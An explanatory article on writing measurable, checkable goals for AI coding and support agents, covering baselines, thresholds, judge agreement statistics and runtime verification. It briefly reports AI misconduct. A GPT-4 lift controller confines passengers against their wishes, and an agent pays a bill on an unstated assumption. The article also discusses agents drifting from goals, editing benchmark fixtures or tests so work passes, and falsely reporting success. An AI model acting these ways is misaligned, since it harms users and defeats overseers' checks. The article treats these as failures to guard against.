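# Specifying measurable goals for automated systems and using them to track progress and drift

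## What makes a goal measurable

A goal is measurable if its wording specifies in advance which observations will show whether someone has reached it. Managers set such goals for staff, and engineers write them into software specifications. More recently, people have also set them for agents, which are automated systems that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Today's agents are usually language models with access to tools. The person or organisation that sets the goal and answers questions about it is the principal. A principal who does not watch each step has little to judge the work by afterwards except the written goal and the traces the work left.

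Suppose a company hands its customer support to an agent. It might write either of these goals:

- Improve the support queue.
- Answer 95% of tickets within four hours, measured weekly from the ticket log, with no rise in reopened tickets.

A ticket is one customer's request, and a customer reopens it when the answer did not help. "Improve the support queue" and the four-hour goal both express the same wish. But suppose that after a month the answers come faster and more customers reopen their tickets. Two fair-minded people could read the same log and disagree about whether the queue had improved. Under the four-hour goal, they would count the reopened tickets and find that the agent had missed the goal because the number rose.

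### The parts of a measurable goal

| Part | Meaning | In the four-hour goal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The quantity or test result by which the principal judges the goal | Share of tickets that got an answer within four hours |
| Baseline | The value of the measure before the work begins, or in a reference run | Not stated |
| Threshold | The value at which the goal counts as met | 95% |
| Constraint | A condition that must stay true along the way | Reopened tickets do not rise |
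| Verifier | Whatever returns the verdict: a program, a separate model or a person | Not stated, though the log is named as the evidence |
| Deadline | The time by which the threshold must hold | Not stated |

The goal still lacks a baseline and a deadline, though it reads as complete. The missing baseline matters most for the constraint. Anyone can check the 95% target without knowing last month's figure, but checking for "no rise" requires a record of how many tickets customers were reopening before the agent started. If the previous month's log shows that 71% of tickets were answered within four hours and 6% were reopened, the goal should include both figures. The missing deadline is easy to overlook because "weekly" sets how often to measure, but not the week by which the figure should reach 95%. Without that deadline, an agent still at 80% in the tenth week has not yet failed to meet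 the goal.

Under IEEE's recommended practice for software requirements (1998), a requirement is verifiable only if a person or machine can check it by a finite, cost-effective process. A script that reads the ticket log every Monday could do the check, as could a supervisor with a spreadsheet, at a higher weekly cost.

The makers of current agents ask for much the same parts. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents a command that keeps its coding agent, Claude Code, working until a condition holds. It recommends one measurable end state, a stated check (such as a test command that exits without error) and any constraints that matter. The user can also add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which sets a deadline in steps of work. A run that ends through that clause has stopped without finishing, so anyone reading the record needs to distinguish it from a run that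 met the condition. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, offers as a good goal "Reduce the time to interactive of the home page to below 1 second". This goal has a clear threshold for the delay before a visitor can use the page, but it doesn't specify which phone or connection to test on. It also has no constraint to stop the agent from meeting the threshold by deleting half the page.

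A percentage target can refer either to a fixed set of cases or to a system's general behaviour. IEEE's example of a verifiable requirement is that a program produce its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds always. Meyer (2011) objected in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard* that this is harder to test than the standard suggests, because a tester must first define suitable probabilistic hypotheses. For the support queue, the objection applies only if 95% refers to how the agent handles tickets in general. Each week is then a sample, and 94% in a quiet week may be bad luck. If 95% refers to the tickets that arrived in a given week, the script counts them all and has nothing to estimate. The wording "Measured weekly from the ticket log" favours this plain count.

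None of this guarantees that the measure reflects what the company wants. An automatic "we have received your message" would count as an answer in many logs, and the constraint on reopened tickets is partly meant to catch such replies.

### Origins

The demand that a term come with a way of checking it is about a century old. Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, kept producing pressures too extreme for any known gauge, so he had to ask what a pressure figure meant when nothing could measure it. In 1927 he answered that a concept amounts to the set of operations used to measure it. Strictly, two ways of measuring length gave two concepts of length, and using one name for both was justified in practice because their results agreed wherever both could be applied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard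 the doctrine that grew from this as extreme and outmoded, but one can adopt the habit of naming the operation without the theory of meaning. Software engineers built a similar habit into the agreement between customer and supplier. Under IEEE's practice, if nobody can devise a method of checking a requirement, the writer should remove or revise it. A joint international standard replaced the IEEE document in 2011, and IEEE (2018) lists a later edition as active. In business, the management writer Peter Drucker argued that every manager, from the head of the firm to the chief clerk, needs clear objectives for what the unit should produce, so that managers can control their own work instead of being dominated from above. In *What Results Should You Expect?*, Drucker traced management by objectives to the DuPont company after the First World War and to Alfred Sloan's General Motors in the 1920s.

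### Goals that end and goals that continue

Clearing a backlog of 400 old tickets is an attainment goal, because the work is over once the agent reaches it. Keeping 95% of new tickets under four hours is a maintenance goal, which the agent has to keep meeting. The distinction comes from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, separates "achieve" goals, which require some property to hold eventually, from "maintain" goals, which require it to hold in every future state unless some other stated property releases the system. Achieve goals generate behaviour, while maintain goals restrict it. The survey also distinguishes soft goals, such as "improve the support queue", which help in choosing between alternatives but whose satisfaction nobody can clearly establish.

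Attainment and maintenance goals call for different evidence. A single observation can show that an attainment goal has been met, but without a deadline no observation can show that it has failed, because the agent might still meet it later. Presumably for this reason, *KAOS Construct Analysis using the UEML Approach Template* (Matulevičius, 2005), which describes the goal types of a requirements method called KAOS, has the target condition hold in some "bounded" future state. One bad week is enough to show that a maintenance goal has failed, but no number of good weeks completes it, so the principal has to choose a period over which to judge it.

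Like many practical goals, the four-hour goal has two parts: the agent has to climb from 71% to 95% and then stay there. Software built for attainment goals handles only the climb. Claude Code, for instance, clears a goal automatically once its condition holds. One of Anthropic's examples is to work through an issue backlog until the queue is empty. If the queue is empty on Friday evening, the goal is cleared, even if new tickets arrive by Monday. For recurring work, Anthropic provides a different command, which starts the agent again at set intervals.

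### Instructions, plans and reward signals

An instruction specifies an action, whereas a goal specifies an outcome and leaves the method open. The distinction is not sharp. One of OpenAI's sample goals begins "Migrate this codebase from JavaScript to TypeScript", which by itself is an instruction. The next sentence makes it a measurable goal by requiring the finished program to compile under TypeScript's strict settings, with no type labels that turn off the checks.

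A plan is one proposed way to reach a goal, and it should be easier to change than the goal. Van Lamsweerde similarly argues that a requirement is one way of achieving a goal, so it is more likely to change than the goal is, and that higher-level goals tend to be more stable. The support agent might plan to write template answers for the 20 most common questions. If the templates raise the share of reopened tickets from 6% to 9%, the agent should drop the templates and keep the goal. Problems start when a step of the plan replaces the goal without anyone noticing. For example, it is easy to verify that all 20 templates are written, but that doesn't measure how long customers wait.

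A reward signal is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust a model's internal parameters before anyone puts the model to use. The model may never receive a written statement of what earned the reward. A goal, in the sense used here, is text given to a model that has already been trained. If an agent misses its target in week three, that changes what it reads in week four but not its parameters. People confuse reward signals with goals partly because the same test can serve both purposes. A suite of software tests, for example, can supply the reward during training and determine when a task is finished during use.

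### Directing the work and judging it

OpenAI explains that the goal text in Codex serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. Claude Code works the same way, using the completion condition as the agent's first directive.

A principal can revise a goal ten times in an afternoon while directing an agent and lose only time, but a goal used to judge the work has to stay fixed while the work changes. If the queue stays at 88% for a month and someone lowers the threshold to 85%, the goal is met even though no customer gets an answer any sooner. The same thing can happen without an edit if the agent starts counting automatic acknowledgements as answers.

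A goal can still change as a company learns, and both products let the user replace one partway through. IEEE's advice on requirements seems right here too. IEEE expects requirements to evolve, and asks for a formal change process that leaves a complete audit trail and lets people review superseded versions alongside the current one. A fixed goal, then, changes only when the principal openly changes it, not through the work itself. Progress figures from before a change still belong to the earlier version.

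It also matters who judges whether a goal has been met. Drucker wanted managers to hold themselves to their objectives. For its agent, Anthropic instead uses a fresh model, separate from the one doing the work, to decide whether the condition holds.

### How a language model agent runs

Much of the evidence on agents and their goals depends on how agents work. A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that runs a loop. The program calls the model, carries out whatever action the output indicates (reading a file, editing it, or calling some other tool), and calls the model again with the result, until the task is complete or the user cancels. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's reply and can contain many tool calls.

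At each call, the model's input includes the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens, or fragments of text, included when sampling from the model. Every model has a context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, input and output together. The input grows with each turn because it includes earlier messages and tool calls, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the window within a single turn. Performance suffers even before the window is full, because a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens rises, according to Anthropic.

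The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Codex may do this automatically on longer tasks, keeping what is relevant and discarding less relevant detail, and it can do so many times. Each summary could lose part of the goal. The four-hour goal is one sentence near the start of a history that may grow to thousands of tickets. If a summary kept "answer tickets within four hours" but dropped the clause about reopened tickets, as it might, the agent would then work towards a different goal.

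One protection is to store the goal outside the history. When a turn ends and no background work is running, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict (not yet met, met, or impossible) with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent uses the reason to guide its next turn. When a user resumes an interrupted session, the program keeps the condition but resets the turn count, the timer and the baseline for token use, so a principal who wants those figures for the whole job has to record them elsewhere. The evaluating model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what is already in the conversation. The support agent would therefore have to run the weekly count and include the output in the conversation.

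### Three questions for a fixed goal

Once the goal is written down and fixed, the principal can use the record of the work to check for progress, drift and completion. Measuring progress requires the baseline as well as the threshold. At 83%, the support agent is halfway from 71% to 95%, but nobody could calculate that without the 71%. Detecting drift requires the constraints, the original wording and, ideally, a reference run for comparison. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* to measure how far simulated trading agents departed from their assigned goals. Confirming completion requires the threshold and a verifier that does not rely solely on the agent's own report. For a maintenance goal such as the support queue, the principal instead checks whether the goal held over the agreed period, and has to check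 again after the next one.

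## Why vague objectives resist testing

Nobody can check a goal for progress, drift or completion unless some possible result would count as failure. "Answer 95% of tickets within four hours" fails if only 94% are answered in time, but it is much harder to name a result that would fail "improve the support queue". Even if replies are slower and more customers reopen their tickets, someone can still point to a politer tone or a lower cost per reply. A person who judges the work after seeing the figures can choose whichever interpretation of the goal suits them, and may well do so without meaning to cheat.

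Suppose an agent has no effect on the queue, and five figures (speed, reopened tickets, satisfaction scores, backlog and cost) are each equally likely to improve or worsen in a given month, independently of one another. The chance that at least one improves is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. A judge who picks the figure afterwards can therefore almost always find a success, or a failure if they prefer. If the company had named one figure beforehand, the agent would have had a 50% chance of passing, and a lower one if the company had also set a threshold well above the baseline. Real figures tend to move together, so 97% is too high, but choosing the figure afterwards still makes it easier to pass.

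*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model's interpretation of a rule changed partway through a task. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it then asked for the lobby. The model shut the doors and locked them in for their own safety. Later, told that some time had passed, it let them out because further confinement risked doing more harm than good. This was one conversation with a model that is now several generations old, so it is little evidence of how often agents behave this way. But an observer using only the First Law would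 struggle to mark either decision as a breach.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing information

A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. A reply after five minutes is quick and one after five days is slow, but no particular minute separates quick replies from slow ones. A company can fix this by setting an arbitrary threshold, such as four hours. A script will then count a ticket as late even if the customer waited only one minute past the threshold and is hardly worse off for it. The company accepts some unreasonable results near the threshold in order to get clear results everywhere else.

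Ambiguity is a different problem from vagueness, because an ambiguous phrase has several distinct meanings. "Clear the backlog" could mean answering 400 old tickets or closing them unanswered. A threshold doesn't help because both readings end with a backlog of zero, so the writer has to say which one they mean.

Sometimes a request is clearly worded but leaves out a fact the agent needs. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish ambiguity, a property of language, from underspecification, which depends on the request and its context together. A request is underspecified if its wording plus everything else available to the agent does not settle which actions the user wants. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request without saying how. The agent could pay it, reject it or ask the user, and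 it pays based on an assumption the user never stated. The same wording would have been enough if the context had included a standing instruction to pay anything under $50. Researchers often test whether agents notice such gaps by removing a fact from a complete task.

| Problem | Example | What blocks the test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Answer quickly" | No agreed point at which quick ends | Set a threshold |
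| Ambiguity | "Clear the backlog" | Answering and closing both bring it to zero | State the intended reading |
| Missing information | "Refund the customers hit by the outage" | The log shows two outages | Supply the fact, or have the agent ask for it |

A single goal can be vague in several ways. In "improve the support queue", "improve" sets no threshold for success, "queue" could mean the waiting time or the whole service, and the request doesn't include last month's figures for comparison. The agent's interpretation of loose wording can also shift over a long task.

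### Measuring vagueness with two judges

Writers are poorly placed to spot unclear wording in their own goals, because they know what they meant. A better check is to give the goal and a batch of outputs to two judges, keep each from seeing the other's verdicts, and count how often they agree. The raw count flatters the goal, though, since two judges who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

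κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of outputs on which the judges agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes an output. Suppose each judge passes half of 100 outputs, and they agree on 70:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Judge A fails | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

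If the verdicts were independent, both judges would pass an output 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both would fail it another 25%, so Pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the judges reached 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 would mean that they never disagreed, and a kappa of 0 would mean that they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

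*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar result from a real document. Three language models were given the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and judged whether particular responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed around 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two judges, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the document's principles differently.

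The researchers also looked at scenarios in which OpenAI's models had responded very differently from one another, and measured how often all five models broke the document's rules. This happened in 9.7% of the scenarios by majority vote of the three judges, and in 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough. A looser rule always yields more objections, and some of the extra ones are surely judge errors, but the rate rose fivefold with the same document and the same responses.

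A low kappa might reflect poor judges instead of poor wording. Keeping the same judges and varying the criterion is one way to separate the two. In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), three model judges rated the same 72 experiments on several criteria. Their kappa was 0.90 for whether a response kept to its stated constraints, 0.25 for whether its meaning was accurate and 0.19 for whether it was functionally complete. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower spread among three judges who sorted 249 failed submissions by what had gone wrong. They agreed most (0.88) on whether someone had modified the code after the last test without checking it again, which anyone can look up in the record. They agreed least (0.55) on whether the tests contained ineffective assertions, which is a matter of opinion.

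Stronger evidence comes from changing only the wording of the rules while keeping the same judges and cases. A study by He and colleagues did this with a procedure that rewrites rules to reduce disagreement about what they mean. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the rewritten rules made a panel's judgments significantly more consistent. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, compared two versions of a scoring rule for its model judge. The stricter version brought the judge closer to the majority view of human experts, with a kappa of 0.54 against 0.46. Human judges have trouble agreeing too. The kappa among the four experts was only 0.42, which limits how well anyone can validate a model judge against them.

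Kappa can be low when one verdict is rare, even if the judges usually agree. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 88. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.33, lower than in the first example even though they agree more often. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which used three model judges to look for contradictions in privacy policies, partly attributes its modest kappas of 0.48 and 0.57 to this effect, since only about 11% of the labels were positive. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore include the raw agreement and each judge's pass rate.

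The pass rates can also suggest how the wording is unclear. In one of the two sets of policies in *Privacy Washing*, Google's model found a contradiction in 6.5% of statement pairs, and OpenAI's found one in 16.4%. When one judge is consistently stricter, the judges may understand the criterion the same way but draw the line in different places, which points to vagueness. In the worked example, the pass rates are equal and the disagreements run both ways, which looks more like two different readings, or carelessness. Having each judge grade the same outputs twice would help rule out carelessness. A third judge also helps because, as *mimeo* (2026) points out, two judges cannot show whether one is an outlier or the measure is unstable.

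High agreement is weaker evidence than low agreement. *Privacy Washing* warns that language models may share biases. Three models that misread a goal in the same way will still agree. A high kappa shows that these judges apply the wording consistently, which is necessary for a test but doesn't make the goal a good one.

### What a finite record can settle

Two judges who agree on every word of a goal may still be unable to say whether a system meets it, because their record stops today and the goal may concern next year. Computer scientists worked out the limits of such records for runtime verification, the practice of checking a running system against a stated property.

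Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions that count as correct. Two kinds of property matter most:

- A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If an execution violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it.
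- A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Whatever the record shows so far, some continuation of it would still satisfy the property.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Empty the backlog without deleting a ticket" splits into the safety property "no deletion happens before the backlog is empty" and the liveness property "the backlog is eventually empty".

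To prove this, take any property P, and let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. S contains every execution in P, plus any extra executions that violate P without doing so at an identifiable moment. Let L be the set of all executions except those extras. An execution in both S and L must then be in P. If L weren't a liveness property, some finite record would have no continuation in L, so all of its continuations would be extras. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S. The theorem means that even a complicated goal can be split into constraints, whose violations will show in the record, and promises, whose violations never will unless the promises have deadlines.

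A program that monitors a system therefore needs more than two possible verdicts. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) argue that two truth values give misleading results, and they propose three. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the record satisfies the property, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the support agent must send no template answers until a supervisor approves them. If the agent sends one before approval, the verdict is permanently false. If the supervisor approves them first, it is permanently true. If neither has happened yet, the verdict is inconclusive because the agent could still follow or break the rule, but a monitor limited to true and false would have to report a success or a failure.

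The table applies these verdicts to some goals for the support desk:

| Goal | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The backlog will eventually be empty | Yes, once it is empty | No |
| The service never fails | No | Yes, at the first failure |
| Every ticket eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every ticket gets an answer within four hours | No | Yes, at the first late answer |
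| The backlog is empty at some point before 17:00 on Friday | Yes | Yes |
| The service does not fail before 31 March | Yes | Yes |

Eventually emptying the backlog is an attainment goal with no deadline, so no record can refute it. Nor can any record confirm that a system never fails, because that maintenance goal has no end date. "Every ticket eventually gets an answer" can be neither confirmed nor refuted. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) analyse the general form of this goal, in which every request must eventually be acknowledged, in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. After any finite record, the next request might wait forever, or all outstanding and future requests might be acknowledged. A monitor for this goal would be useless because its verdict would always be inconclusive.

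Time limits change this, but their effect depends on what they apply to. As Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, the promise that something good will happen eventually is a classic liveness property, whereas the promise that it will happen within a set time has many characteristics of safety. A four-hour limit on each ticket makes the goal refutable, but new tickets keep arriving, so the company can confirm the goal only if it also sets an end date for the whole goal, after which nothing can affect the verdict. Amjad and colleagues prove that, in general, a finite record is certain to settle whether a property holds only if the property is a safety property and a finite record can also confirm it whenever it holds. In practice, this assumes that the log keeps running. If it stops on Thursday with tickets still waiting, nobody can tell whether the agent met the Friday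 deadline.

A principal may want some answer before the end date. Amjad and colleagues describe an extension that splits "inconclusive" into presumptively true and presumptively false, according to whether the property would count as true if the execution stopped now. Their example of a light that flashes on and off shows how arbitrary these verdicts can be. For the property that the light is on infinitely often, the verdict depends entirely on whether it was on at the last observation. A goal of repeatedly emptying a support queue would have the same problem if the queue emptied every Friday evening and filled again by Monday. Presumptive verdicts work as dated status reports, but they don't settle whether the agent has met the goal.

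All of this assumes that someone can tell, at each moment, whether the backlog is empty or the service has failed. If one engineer counts a page that takes ten seconds to load as a failure and another doesn't, the monitor has no definite condition to check, and adding a deadline won't fix that.

### The case for leaving goals open

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, argues that ambitious goals can mislead a search. The steps that lead to a major discovery often don't resemble it, so a searcher who keeps only what looks closer to the goal will discard some of those steps. For example, a robot rewarded for getting nearer to the exit of a maze can get stuck in a dead end right beside it. In mazes of this kind, Lehman and Stanley had more success with a search that ignored the exit and rewarded behaviour unlike anything it had tried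 before.

This seems right for work whose route nobody knows. A company that wants new ideas for its support desk shouldn't score each rough idea by its resemblance to a finished product. But the argument counts against steering by closeness to a goal, and much less against having a test. Lehman and Stanley could compare their methods only because they could check whether a robot had reached the exit. Exploration can also have a measurable goal, such as trying ten different changes to the support process by Friday and recording the waiting times under each. Open-ended requests like "find bugs in this program" can have measurable goals too.

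Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule specifies what is required before anyone acts ("do not drive above 55 miles an hour"), whereas a standard leaves a court to work that out afterwards ("do not drive at excessive speed"). In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone has to predict or decide how they apply. Rules therefore tend to cost less overall when similar cases come up often, and standards when cases are rare or varied. By this reasoning, the company should define "answered" precisely because it will apply the word to thousands of tickets a month, but it can leave "treat bereaved customers with tact" to a supervisor.

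He and colleagues accept that open standards have a legitimate place, but add that a standard's value depends on the institutions that guard against misinterpretation. American courts follow earlier rulings, higher courts review lower ones' decisions, and judges can strike down a law too vague to guide behaviour. Developers who trained models on principles such as "Choose the response that is most worthwhile" had nothing comparable. A company could build a modest version by naming someone to decide unclear cases and keeping a file of past decisions, which would make the standard more like a rule as the decisions accumulated.

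Another objection is that no drafter can cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this point from the economics and law of contracts. Contracts have gaps because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify every fact that matters. An agreement to "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday" for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more, or to have a third party fill it. Contracts between people still work despite these gaps because they come with implied terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract never mentions vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and may knock it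 over.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, but written goals have the same gaps. The four-hour goal doesn't forbid the agent to insult customers, and no list of constraints would ever be complete. A model trained on human writing may supply many of the implied terms unprompted, though the principal can't be sure which ones. A gap in a goal is different from vagueness in its wording. "100 pounds" and "Tuesday" are exact, so a court can settle most disputes about the peas by checking a scale and a calendar, and needs judgment only for the hurricane.

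A precise target can also make the work worse, a harder objection that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. Teachers paid by their students' test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may then be better, even though the scores are easy to collect. Likewise, if the company has no good measure of whether the agent's advice is correct, a strict four-hour target could encourage fast, wrong answers. The company might do better to relax the target to a day and have a supervisor grade a weekly sample for accuracy. The grading brings back an open standard, but a second supervisor can grade the same sample independently, and the company can calculate the kappa between their grades.

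## Writing a goal that can be checked

Once a principal has decided that work needs a firm test, writing the goal takes eight steps. The order matters because the principal must choose what to measure before recording a baseline, and needs the baseline to set a threshold without guessing.

1. State the outcome, meaning what should be true when the work is done.
2. Choose the measure.
3. Record the baseline.
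4. Set the threshold.
5. Name the verifier and the evidence it will use.
6. List the constraints.
7. Set the scope (which files, tools and data the agent may use) and the budget.
8. Say what the agent should report if it gets stuck.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* has an example that suits all eight steps, the checkout service of an online shop. The goal starts as "Improve performance" and becomes reducing 95th-percentile latency on a checkout benchmark to below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests keep passing. Latency is the delay between a request and its response, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test requests that anyone can run again. A 95th-percentile latency of 120 ms means that 95% of requests take 120 ms or less.

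### From an outcome to a measure

"Improve performance" could mean shortening the customer's wait, handling more orders at once, or lowering the server bill. If the shop wants customers to wait less when they pay, its goal states that outcome and leaves out methods, such as storing answers for reuse, because the agent may find that the delay has another cause. In *Value Requirements* (2019), the requirements consultant Tom Gilb does the same with an expert user's request for "shortcuts to save me time". He drops the shortcuts as an amateur's design suggestion and keeps the saving of time, measured as the average number of minutes a given type of user needs for a given task. OpenAI warns that an outcome can also be too narrow, as "Fix the failing checkout test" may be if the real fault lies in another component that checkout depends on.

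The Goal-Question-Metric method helps a writer derive measures from a goal. It began as a way to evaluate defects in projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. *The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, starts from a goal with four parts: a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. The writer breaks the issue into questions, then identifies the data that would answer each one. The table compares part of the paper's example with a version for the checkout service.

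| Level | Example from Basili and colleagues | Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve the timeliness of change request processing, from the project manager's viewpoint | Improve the speed of checkout, from the customer's viewpoint |
| Question | What is the current processing speed? | How long do the slower checkouts take now? |
| Measure | Average time, standard deviation, share of cases over the upper limit | 95th-percentile latency |
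| Question | Is performance improving? | Is the wait getting shorter? |
| Measure | Current average ÷ baseline average × 100 | Current 95th percentile ÷ baseline × 100 |

The viewpoint is easy to leave out, but it changes the questions and metrics derived from the goal. From the finance director's viewpoint, the questions would be about the cost of servers per order, and an agent could do well on those while customers waited longer. The method doesn't supply a threshold for satisfactory performance, so Basili and colleagues ask the project manager for a subjective evaluation.

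A named measure can still mean different things to different people. Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, separates the scale, which defines what the number counts and in what units, from the meter, which is a practical way to measure a system on that scale. One scale can have several meters, such as a quick weekly check and a slower, more accurate one before release. Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* describes a dispute that a clear scale would prevent. A developer stops the clock when a report begins to appear, and a user stops it when the whole report has appeared, so they disagree about whether the same software is fast enough. For checkout, the scale could be the time from the customer's request to the complete response, and the meter is the benchmark.

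A percentile limit can catch slow requests that a limit on the average would miss. Suppose 90 of 100 requests take 60 ms and the other ten take 600 ms. The mean is 114 ms, which meets a limit of 120 ms even though one request in ten takes five times that long. The 95th percentile is 600 ms, which fails the same limit. A limit on the 95th percentile doesn't cover the slowest 5% of requests, so a shop that worries about them needs another limit, such as no request over two seconds.

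### Baseline, threshold and verifier

OpenAI's checkout goal omits the baseline of 180 ms, which appears only in the explanation that follows. The goal should include that figure, along with the version of the code and the machine that produced it, because moving the benchmark to a faster machine could otherwise bring latency below 120 ms with no change to the service. A baseline also shows whether the service met the goal before the agent started. Since latency varies from run to run, the 180 ms should come from several runs.

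Because the limit is 120 ms, an agent that cuts latency from 180 ms to 135 ms has to keep working. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 120 ms, but a real team should have a reason for its limit, such as what its customers notice or what a contract requires. Gilb describes a company that had agreed to keep an aircraft telephone system running 99.9999999% of the time, which allows about three hundredths of a second of downtime a year. Nobody in the parent company had ever achieved that or knew how, and the company had to renegotiate or go bankrupt.

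The writer should also state whether a higher or lower number is better. One of Gilb's own examples from 2005 uses a scale that counts goods returned for repair or replacement, and sets the goal at 50% or more and the failure level at 40% or less. Read literally, the goal is met only if customers return at least half of what the company sells.

If the goal names the benchmark as the evidence, the agent can't time a few easy requests and report those instead. In Claude Code, the agent would also have to leave the benchmark and test results in the conversation, where the evaluating model can read them.

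The goal has to mention everything the verifier will check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults that researchers use to test coding agents. In 10% of the tasks, the description lacked information that the solver needed, such as an exact name or string. An agent could repair such a fault sensibly and still fail because it chose a different name. If the shop's correctness tests check for a particular error message when a card is declined, the goal should either give the message or point the agent to the tests.

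### Constraints, limits and blocked work

Passing the correctness tests is a constraint. It rules out gaining speed by skipping work, such as the tax calculation, provided that a test covers it. The principal should write down any serious requirement that the tests miss. For a checkout service, one might be that each order leads to exactly one charge.

OpenAI's fuller version of the goal tells the agent to use "only the checkout service, benchmark fixtures, and related tests", where fixtures are the prepared data on which the benchmark runs. This instruction rules out changes elsewhere, such as taking computing power from the shop's search page, but "use" might include editing the fixtures and tests that determine whether the goal has been met. An agent that replaced the test orders with smaller ones could reach 120 ms without making any real order faster. One of Anthropic's sample constraints,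 "no other test file is modified", could be adapted to prevent this.

A budget prevents an endless search. Someone who doesn't know what budget to set can first try the task once at a cheap setting. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) combined one such run, costing 11 cents, with data from four other coding tasks. The run cut the typical error in predicting the task's cost under other settings from 161% to 36%. To cover the true cost in 90% of cases, the budget still had to be 1.9 times the estimate.

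The last clause deals with failure. If the benchmark won't run, an agent without instructions might switch to another test or declare success because the code looks faster. OpenAI's version has it stop and report the attempts it made, the evidence it gathered, the obstacle and the input it would need to continue. With invented details for the machine, the runs and the turn limit, the whole goal might read:

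> Bring 95th-percentile checkout latency, from request to complete response, under 120 ms on the checkout benchmark. The baseline is 180 ms, the median of ten runs on the staging machine with the current release. Use the same machine and number of runs for the final figure. All correctness tests must pass, and each order must produce exactly one charge. Edit only the checkout service, and leave the benchmark, its data and the tests as they are. After every attempt, note the change, the result and what to try next. Stop after 40 turns. If the benchmark fails to run or you have no sound option left, report what you tried, what you found, what is blocking you and what you need.

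Before work starts, the writer can test a written goal by giving it to two engineers, or two language models, and comparing what they produce. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for software specifications, on the principle that differences in externally visible behaviour reveal ambiguity in the text. Two agents can acceptably use different methods to speed up checkout, but if one stops timing when the first part of the response arrives and the other waits for the whole response, the definition of latency needs work.

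### Three templates

OpenAI recommends six parts for a Codex goal, and Anthropic recommends three for Claude Code. Planguage, a planning language that Gilb developed over several decades for software and engineering projects, has many more. The five that matter most here include the scale and the meter, which were defined earlier. The other three are "Past", which is a baseline, "Goal", which is a level that counts as success, and "Tolerable", which is the border between failure and an acceptable result.

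| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Planguage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and measure | Outcome | One measurable end state | Scale |
| Baseline | None | None | Past |
| Threshold | Within the outcome | Within the end state | Tolerable and Goal |
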